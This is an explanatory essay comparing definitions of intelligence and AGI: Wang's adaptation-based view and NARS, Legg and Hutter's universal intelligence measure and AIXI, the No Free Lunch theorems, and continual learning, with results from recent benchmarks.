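Suppose a railway station has two programs that tell passengers when trains leave. One looks up the official timetable and is never wrong, because the trains run exactly to time. The other starts with no timetable and learns by watching the trains. It gets four answers in ten wrong in its first week and one in ten by its third month.

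Any station manager would choose the lookup program, and Wang would not object, since he thinks a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient when little changes. But he would call only the learner intelligent. For him the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. If the railway changes its timetable, the lookup program will give wrong answers until someone updates it, while the learner will get worse for a time and then recover. If trains left at random, neither program would help. Intelligence in Wang's sense is therefore useful when the world changes, but not too fast.

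The learner can also be wrong without failing to adapt. Suppose the 8:05 train has left ten minutes late on eight of the last ten Mondays, and the learner tells a passenger she has time for a coffee. This Monday the train leaves on time and she misses it. Wang still counts the advice as adaptive, because he uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adapt and judges the attempt by the experience behind it. The test in *A General Theory of Intelligence* is whether the system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past. A learner that concluded from the same ten Mondays that the train always leaves early would fail this test, even if the train left early the next time.

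Wang implemented these ideas in a program called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Each belief in NARS has two numbers where probability theory would use one. Its frequency is the share of the evidence that supports it. Its confidence is *w* / (*w* + *k*), where *w* is the amount of evidence and *k* is a constant, usually 1. If the only evidence is one Monday when a train was late, the belief that the train runs late on Mondays has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. If the 8:05 was late on eight of ten days, the belief that it runs late has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.91. More evidence makes a belief harder to change, but confidence never reaches 1, so new experience can always revise the belief.

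NARS starts with rules of inference and almost no skills, and its experience largely determines which problems it can solve. A copy that has run for a year can do far more than a new one, but both use the same rules, so the definition gives little reason to call the older copy more intelligent. The definition thus avoids the odd result that Chen found in Chollet's, that people become less intelligent as they grow up. But it also implies that even a very good education need not make anyone more intelligent.

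### How much success should count

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, one of several published commentaries on the article, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accepted much of the definition but thought that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. They argued that this would better fit how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. A crow that changes its approach to a puzzle box after each failure impresses few people until it gets the food. The change would also bring the definition closer to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards.

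The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wang's test already includes success, but only in a world that goes on much as before. A system that adapts well will usually do well there, so its record over many tasks is good evidence. The record is misleading when the world changes abruptly, or when a system succeeds by luck or because its makers supplied the answer. Wang is right to discount success in those cases, but his test is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened if the future had resembled the past.

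Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept the formula but added that the adaptation is "discretionarily constrained". Judging by its title, a third commentary, Stone's (2020) *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, favors a wider definition. Wang's definition excludes most of what engineers have built as AI, including every chess program that doesn't learn as it plays. Wang accepts this because he thinks "AI" covers several different fields that share a name for historical reasons.

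Wang also doesn't use a score. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that people can sometimes compare things that they can't measure because there is no natural unit or because some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one system might learn from many kinds of input, while another might adapt faster to the single kind it can use. Wang's definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent. Chollet's formula would, but only after someone had decided how much each task was worth.

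### Support among researchers

*Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) reported preliminary results of a survey about definitions of intelligence. According to Chen, 56 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, more than for any of the other eight. Chen describes the respondents as experts, including researchers and AI engineers. Monett and Lewis describe them more loosely as "a cross sector of professionals", and recruited at least some of them by open invitation, as in CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*. People who answer such an invitation probably care more about definitions than most of their colleagues do, so the figure is a poor estimate of opinion in the field. Respondents could also agree with more than one definition. The survey came before the 2019 article, so they were judging an earlier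 statement of a definition that Wang had held since 1995.

Still, the result is some evidence that Wang's definition meets Carnap's requirement of similarity, because it suggests that many people who use the word "intelligence" in their work mean something close to what Wang means, but it can't show that the definition is fruitful.

Xu's *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) builds on this view, starting from the axiom that any intelligent information system can learn, "that is, it can adapt". The axiom makes learning necessary for intelligence but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Xu's full definition of AGI adds an open environment, limited computing resources and other principles. Fletcher and Khan think such definitions are useful because they separate intelligence from stored competence. A search engine, for example, can retrieve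 more facts than any person knows, but nobody calls it an AGI.

### Suntans, bacteria and migrating birds

The most common criticism is that far too many things adapt. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, cite human skin, which adapts to sunlight by tanning, and bird migration, which is partly instinctive. Chen adds bacteria, viruses that can infect several species, and tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and very high pressure. He also mentions jumping spiders, which hunt different prey with different movements.

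Wang's wording excludes most of these. He counts only changes that happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its experience. When bacteria become resistant to a drug over many generations, the change comes from mutation and selection, and no single bacterium has to learn anything. The tardigrade's toughness and the bird's inherited route are fixed abilities, so they count as instinct. A bird that finds a better route after a bad crossing does adapt in his sense, and so does a spider that works out a new approach by trial and error. Wang would credit both with a little intelligence. He would not see this as a defect, because he treats intelligence as a matter of degree and wants his definition to cover animals.

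The suntan is a better counterexample than it first appears, because it develops within one lifetime, depends on past exposure, and helps if the future is as sunny as the past. The openness condition rules it out, because skin has one response to one kind of problem and nobody can give it a new task. Psychologists rarely state such conditions. Wang argues that this is because they compare people with people, and every human mind works with insufficient knowledge and resources, so the condition would not distinguish one person from another. The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai do praise the words "insufficient knowledge" for conveying that the problem is new to the system.

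The human immune system is harder to exclude. It meets viruses that the person's ancestors never encountered, it has a limited number of cells and little time, and it keeps a record of what worked. All its tasks are of one kind, but Wang allows every system to have limits on the *form* of its input, and for the immune system that form could be the shape of a molecule. He could reply that it isn't an information-processing system, though many biologists would describe it as one. Or he could say its range is too small, but he sets no minimum range.

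Gignac and Szodorai's definition does exclude it. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through "perceptual-cognitive" processes. But Wang warns against definitions that depend on words such as "cognition", which are as hard to define as intelligence itself. Chen considers counting only adaptations that rest on a system's beliefs and desires, but rejects this because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test.

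Gignac and Szodorai also complain that it is often unclear whether an adaptation has succeeded. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, may be useful on the whole and still lead to bad decisions. Wang's answer draws on NARS, which reproduces several human biases. He regards these biases as unavoidable in any system that must decide before it has considered everything. They count as errors only by the standards of classical logic and probability theory, which do not account for the time and resources that thinking takes.

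### Planning for what has never happened

Chen thinks the definition is also too narrow. He argues that adaptation is always to an environment that already exists, so the definition puts too much weight on reacting to the present and too little on preparing for the future.

This isn't quite fair to Wang, who describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations. Chen himself notes that Wang also uses the term for changing the environment to suit the system's own desires. A town that builds a flood wall after a flood is adapting, and so is a town that builds one beforehand based on its rainfall records.

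The remaining difficulty is with the test of whether a plan would work if the future were consistent with the past. Suppose a river has never risen above three metres, and an engineer calculates that faster snowmelt could take it to five. If it then reaches five metres, this is inconsistent with the record of water levels but consistent with the physics of snow and rivers, which people also learned from experience. Wang says that the future must resemble the past "in the relevant aspects", and working out which aspects are relevant is much of what a good planner does. His definition therefore allows for foresight but gives no extra credit for it, so a town that foresaw its first flood and a town that waited for it may both count as adaptive.

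Michael Timothy Bennett gives foresight more weight. In a 2025 overview of AGI research, he treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist" that can plan and carry out useful experiments and learn what causes what. Planning an experiment means preparing for results that nobody has seen, often in conditions that have never existed. Bennett shares Wang's concern with scarcity, since he thinks the main obstacles are now the amounts of data and energy that AI systems need. But his definition is further from ordinary usage. Wang says any definition of intelligence should include the average human being, who is not a scientist. Bennett's standard is fair only if science is a more disciplined version of what anyone does to find out why a lamp won't light. Someone must also decide which experiments are useful, and that depends on results as well as on learning.

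### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues keep adaptation but drop the word "general". They want AI researchers to aim at Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. Wang requires a learner only to make a reasonable attempt, but SAI has to end up better than people, so neither bacteria nor people qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition closest to Chollet's but reject his advice to measure progress against human intelligence. That fits a little awkwardly with their own requirement that SAI exceed humans.

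They argue that a goal for the field must be feasible, and that it isn't feasible to build a system that already performs well at an enormous range of tasks. Finite resources spread over endless tasks would leave almost nothing for each, and no single learning method is best for every problem (the "No Free Lunch" theorem). A system that adapts doesn't need to have every skill at once. If it has room for ten skills and can learn any of a thousand in a day, then by the next day it can have whichever one it needs.

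This is how Goldfeder and colleagues can require breadth and still recommend specialization. They don't want one AI to fold both proteins and laundry, because they expect a specialist to do either job better. It is less clear whether SAI then describes the learner that could have taken up either job or the specialist it became. Under Chollet's distinction between a learning system and its skill program, the intelligence would belong to the learner.

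Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, the speed of learning new tasks, also doesn't account for limited resources. Suppose one system learns a task in ten hours on a single chip and another learns it in one hour on a thousand chips. The second is ten times as fast but uses a hundred times as much computing. Goldfeder and colleagues mention "realistic resource constraints" in their discussion but don't include them in the measure.

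### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues dropped the word "general" because they think even human intelligence isn't general. People who call it general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, walk over rough ground and reason about space, or that human beings can specialize in anything, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because the people who make them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. Evolution fitted people for survival, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although engineers have found chess much easier to automate. Other animals can do things that people do badly, such as navigating by echo.

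In a December 2025 reply on X, Demis Hassabis said Yann LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. When Hassabis called brains "extremely general", he meant only what they could *learn* with unlimited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because real people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

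The point about functions is correct, but failing to learn most functions is weak evidence that people are specialized in any sense that matters. One kind of function is a rule that takes *n* yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of facts, and a rule may give either answer to each, so there are 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> possible rules. With three facts there are 256 rules, and with ten there are about 10<sup>308</sup>. Writing down an arbitrary rule for 60 facts would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> bits, and no brain or ordinary-sized computer could store most of these rules. But almost all of them are patternless, meaning that their shortest description is roughly as long as the full table of answers, and nobody needs to learn rules like that.

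Chess is a better example, because it has plenty of pattern and people still play it far worse than machines. But Magnus Carlsen did learn chess, and his losses to computers show a limit on how *well* people can learn, while Hassabis was talking about *what* they can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people can't adapt to many tasks "at a high level", and for chess they base that level on how well machines play. By that standard, a learner stops being general whenever someone builds a better specialist. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since even a cheap laptop could compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory. To grade real learners, someone would have to specify how well they must learn and how much time, memory and data they may use. Wang identifies those quantities as the ones that matter, but he does not say how much of each a generally intelligent system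 should need.

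## The view that intelligence is success across many environments

Wang includes a shortage of knowledge and resources in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, consider such additions either unnecessary or wrong. If every real machine runs short of resources, a definition need not mention it. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

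Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results, as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this definition by looking for what was common to ten earlier ones, including Dearborn's and Pintner's from the 1921 symposium. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. The reward replaces instructions, much as treats do when training a dog.

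### The formula

Let *V*(π, μ) be the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. *K*(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity (*H* in Chollet's notation), the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

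Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights for infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong.

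The weights also limit the effect of bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, and under their formula it scores better on average, because the same game without the gun has a shorter description and so gets more weight.

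Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute *K*.

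### Where learning comes in

Legg and Hutter deliberately left learning out of their definition. Psychologists often list the abilities that make up intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and prefer not to say which ones an agent needs.

An agent still has to learn in order to score well, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The best guess is one if the coins are fair and two if both nearly always land heads, so a good player has to watch the coins. Learning speed also matters. Another of their environments rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, and the reward halves every round. An agent that takes five rounds longer to notice this collects 1/32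 as much.

But the formula rewards learning only when it improves an agent's results. An agent with the right behaviour for a vast number of situations stored in a table would score as well as one that worked everything out, and Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" which method it uses. Chollet's formula would give the table almost no credit, because its makers had supplied the answers. A model with frozen settings could also score well under Legg and Hutter's definition, as long as its actions depended on everything that had happened so far. The definition therefore gives a single number without reducing intelligence to a single capacity, though in practice an agent must learn to score highly.

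### The choice of reference machine

Gurevich's objection about programming languages applies here too. Legg and Hutter define *K* relative to a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that someone has to choose in advance. Which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on this choice.

Suppose there are only two environments, x and y. On the first reference machine, x has a complexity of 1 and y a complexity of 4, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/16. On the second machine, the complexities are swapped. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in x and 0.1 in y, and agent B's is 0.1 in x and 0.9 in y.

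| Reference machine | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| First (x is simple) | 0.456 | 0.106 |
| Second (y is simple) | 0.106 | 0.456 |

Legg and Hutter knew that an environment's weight depends on the choice of machine. Changing the machine can multiply or divide that weight by at most a fixed factor, which is 8 in this example, and they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

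Hutter later helped to show how large the difference can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment that gives no reward for ever after the action AIXI would choose first, and the maximum reward for ever after any other. They then choose the weights so that this environment has, say, 99.9 per cent of the total. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that the score of any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, can be brought arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing the right reference machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective", the words Chollet used for the value of one range of tasks over another.

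These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for allowing only natural ones. One proposal is to accept a machine only if a standard machine can imitate it with a short program. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

Later researchers have had more success in repairing AIXI than in repairing the score. With badly chosen weights, AIXI may start out assigning a very high probability to disaster if it departs from some routine. It then never departs from the routine, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the error. A system that only predicts is less vulnerable to this problem because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors to such predictions, but that no similar guarantee is possible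 for AIXI.

The remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent that, on any reference machine, eventually does about as well on average as its situation allows. However, that agent will try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may get permanently stuck somewhere with poor rewards. Exploration also changes only how an agent behaves, not the formula, so anyone comparing A with B must still decide how much x and y count.

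### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as "not feasible", citing the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem is more specific than their summary of it. Wolpert, who proved the first versions, states in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that all algorithms perform equally well on average *if every problem is equally likely* and performance is measured only on cases the algorithm has not yet seen.

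Suppose the 256 possible rules for three yes-or-no facts are all equally likely, and a learner sees seven of the eight combinations of facts, each with the answer yes. Two rules remain, one that says yes to the eighth combination and one that says no. Both are still equally likely, so the seven answers don't help the learner predict the eighth. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general result that, if all rules are equally likely and there are *k* possible answers, each answer has a probability of 1/*k* on every unseen case, however much data the learner has.

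Legg and Hutter's weights change the outcome because they are larger for environments with shorter programs. On an ordinary machine, "always yes" has a shorter program than "yes except in the eighth case". If the difference is five bits, the first rule is 32 times as likely, so the learner should expect a yes in the eighth case.

Legg and Hutter had already answered that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to them because they do not weight environments equally. They are correct, but unequal weights aren't always enough, since some also leave every algorithm with the same average. For problems in which an algorithm searches for the best value of a function, Igel and Toussaint showed in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the averages are equal exactly when any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. Weighting by simplicity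 breaks this condition, because an orderly arrangement has a shorter program than a scrambled one. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that some search methods then do better than others. But they also proved that, under weak assumptions, no method that a computer can run does much better than random search on average. Search is only one kind of task, but the result shows that escaping the theorem doesn't guarantee a high score.

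Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources, but an agent has no reason to spread its energy evenly over all tasks when the weights are so uneven. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments carries all but a thousandth of the weight, and ignoring the rest would lower an agent's score by at most 0.001. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, for instance by storing AIXI's early moves in a table.

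Nobody could build a table that large, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a near-perfect score is out of reach in practice. But the definition doesn't require one, because it is a scale and sets no level that a machine has to reach. Temperature is a useful scale even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero. Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, gives no weight to useless tasks that people can't do, so it avoids the theorem in much the same way as Legg and Hutter's measure.

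A better objection is that Legg and Hutter need to justify these particular weights. Wolpert says that people who use algorithmic complexity to refute his theorem have simply assumed that some problems are more likely than others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. An infinite set of environments requires unequal weights, but many other sets of weights would meet that requirement.

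### From a formula to a test

Since no program can compute *K*, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. They would replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks people or machines to complete series of letters. The series a, d, g, j (followed by m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (followed by g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter praised the test, but its problems are passive, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

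In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor, the anytime intelligence test. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They left out environments in which the agent's actions stop making a difference, since the examiner would learn little from them. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behaviour earns 0 on average. The test starts with a very simple environment and a short time limit. Agents that do well move to a more complex environment and those that do badly move to a simpler one, so the examiner spends little time on problems that are far too easy or too hard. Because the test runs in real time, it also favours quick agents, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula.

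In 2011 a group that included both men tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns from rewards. The two got similar scores. Few people would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so either the simplified test was too crude or simple artificial environments leave out most of what people are good at. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already noted that the human brain is quite specialized for information from the human senses, and wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

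### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI means nothing until the speaker specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score them and what resources the system may use. The core of the proof is that a system that doesn't do equally well at everything can pass a standard when all the weight is on a task it does better, and fail the same standard when all the weight is on a task it does worse. Majumdar applies the same reasoning to definitions based on learning. If a learner does well only on some kinds of task, "can learn anything" has no clear meaning until someone says which tasks are likely to come up.

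Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but the proof supports only a weaker claim. If the standard allows a system to fail 5 per cent of tasks, Majumdar moves slightly more than 5 per cent of the weight to a task that the system fails. A system that passed every task before the change would still meet the standard if 5 per cent or less of the weight were moved.

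Legg and Hutter's definition satisfies Majumdar's main demand, because it states how much every environment counts once someone has chosen a reference machine. Legg and Hutter also hoped that basing the weights on computation would free the measure from the preferences of any culture or species, but such preferences can still affect it through the choice of machine.

One way to avoid choosing weights would be to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This ranking would be the same on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ranks above another in this sense if all computable environments count. Wherever two agents would act differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment rewards the first forever for its choice and gives the second nothing. Leaving such environments out, as most people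 would happily do, would mean choosing weights.

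## The view that lasting learning from experience is what AGI requires

On Legg and Hutter's measure, a model with frozen settings can score well if it makes good use of a full record of what has happened so far. Most deployed models don't have that record. Each new conversation with a chatbot starts from the same model, and whatever the user taught it before is lost unless other software saved it. Some researchers and commentators think the main thing current systems lack is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning while people use the system and to retain what it learns without losing what it already knew.

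### Why learning should continue after release

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to this view by trying to use language models in his own work. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts or pick clips to post, and rated the models five out of ten. He complained that they did not improve from there, whereas his human editors became extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his style partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it kept none of this for the next session.

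He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next pupil written notes about it. His standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human editor would. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces a passage from December 2025 in which he applied the argument to AGI, writing that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or "AGI is not imminent".

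Patel's argument makes continual learning necessary for AGI, but his reasons are mostly about work. He writes that people are useful less for their "raw intelligence" than for their ability to build up context and learn from failures, and he says that "baby general intelligence" powers a coding agent he admires. Someone could accept this and conclude that the models are intelligent but make poor employees. The argument counts against calling them AGI only if AGI means something that can do people's jobs, as in OpenAI's charter. In that case, Patel is defining AGI by performance and adding the claim that this performance requires continual learning.

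Language models learned from what people have written. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue that this supply of data is nearly exhausted in mathematics, coding and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent that acts and observes the results makes its own data, which improve as the agent does. AlphaProof, for example, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long stream of experience. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and diet for months, with rewards based on measurements such as resting heart rate.

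Silver and Sutton are arguing about superhuman ability, and they already credit language models with a "sweeping level of generality". AlphaProof is also better evidence for learning from experience than for lifelong learning, since a developer could train a model on those hundred million proofs and then freeze it. Sutton has a separate argument that an agent should never stop learning, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page about his new company, Oak Lab, calls the "big world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. This is close to Wang's assumption that knowledge is always insufficient.

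Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works on superintelligence at his own company, would change the goal. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He thinks the term arose as a reaction to narrow AI. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, then improved models at everything more or less at once, and people came to imagine a finished mind that could do every job. Sutskever would like to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who could become a programmer or a doctor. When Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can *learn* every job instead of one that already knows them all, Sutskever agreed.

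Sutskever comes closer than the others to a single-capacity definition, although he offers it for superintelligence, not AGI. His student would need to learn quickly as well as remember, since someone who never forgot anything but took fifty years to qualify as a doctor would not fit his description.

### Learning quickly and remembering for long

Suppose a firm hires two clerks to process invoices under its own rules. Rosa learns the rules in an hour on Monday and works perfectly all week, but she forgets them by the following Monday and needs another hour. Tom needs forty hours of training and never has to repeat it. Over a year of fifty working weeks, Rosa spends fifty hours learning and Tom spends forty. If the firm rewrites its rules every four weeks, Rosa spends four hours on each version and Tom still needs forty.

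Rosa would score far higher than Tom on Chollet's formula, because she needs so little experience and the formula has no term for what happens to the skill afterwards. Patel would probably prefer Tom, at least while the rules stay the same.

AI systems can differ in a similar way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that have fixed weights and keep what they learn in an external store. Agents that learned from instruction succeeded 2.6 times as often as agents with no memory, and 1.6 times as often as agents that learned from experience. But after passing a task once, the instructed agents passed it again on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for agents that learned from experience. The sample was small, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 47 percentage points.

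### Where a system can keep what it learns

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Changing them is the most thorough way to teach a model, since doing so can affect anything it does afterwards. Changing them can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material destroys old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989.

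Training a model on something new can make it forget what it learned earlier, and this can happen even in a model with only two weights. The model multiplies its first input by *w*<sub>1</sub> and its second by *w*<sub>2</sub>, and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only *w*<sub>1</sub>, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one is 4. Weights of *w*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1 would give the right answer in both cases, but training on the new case alone doesn't change *w*<sub>2</sub>. Mixing in old examples would solve the problem here, though a system that learned on the job for years would have a great many to retrain on.

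*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on one fact after another. Varied examples of a fact helped the models use it to answer new questions more than strict repetition did. Some forgetting was only partial, in that a model might stop giving a fact as its answer while the probabilities it assigned still showed a trace of the fact. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. He and his colleagues had published that algorithm as a remedy for a different problem, in which a network loses its ability to learn anything new after long training. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, proposes a separate "sleep" phase in which a model absorbs new facts with less forgetting.

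A model can also learn without any change to its weights, from examples and corrections in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. This learning lasts only while the text stays there. When a session grows too long, the software may replace the text with a summary that loses details. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming agent, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard for because the summary had left out the reason for it. A longer window doesn't remove the problem entirely. According to the mathematical analysis in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), tasks in the same context interfere with one another, and some interference remains however long the context is. The interference is worse when later tasks resemble earlier ones.

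Finally, a system can write notes or save programs in files outside the model and read them in later sessions. The files can last indefinitely, but they help only if the system records the right things and finds them when it needs them.

### What tests of long use have found

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that works out these conventions early can answer later questions with fewer searches, until the database changes halfway through and some of its knowledge goes out of date. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem.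 Gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivered:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, gains 25 per cent of the possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best actual result, 25.4 per cent, with only the full record of its earlier work in the context window. ACE, a dedicated memory system running on GPT-5.4, cost twice as much and gained 8.6 per cent. The sequences were only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the full record.

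None of those systems changed its weights. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) directly compared learning through notes with learning through weight changes, using puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. The system worked through 200 problems based on 25 rules. Each rule appeared eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so a stored answer was useless. The system received one penalty point for each worked example it requested and each wrong answer, and 16 if it failed. The researchers then stopped all learning and gave the system 100 new problems with the old rules and 100 with rules it had never met. They compared its penalty points with those of the same system when its memory was wiped before every problem.

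| Model and what it kept | Saving on rules it had met | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: its own notes | None measurable | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B: the worked examples it had paid for | 37% | None measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes and programs, with expert guidance on what to save | 74% | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B: weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

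Notes could preserve a skill, but only changing the weights made a model better at puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the trained model had a stronger teacher. Lenton and colleagues partly allowed for this by having the same teacher write notes for Qwen, with expert guidance for both models. These notes saved 34 per cent on familiar rules but nothing measurable on new ones. Some of the benefit of training came from learning to operate the *harness*, the software around the model. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler set-up. Afterwards it solved about 50 in the harness, so it had learned something about the puzzles as well. Most of the runs used fairly small models, and stronger ones might take more useful notes.

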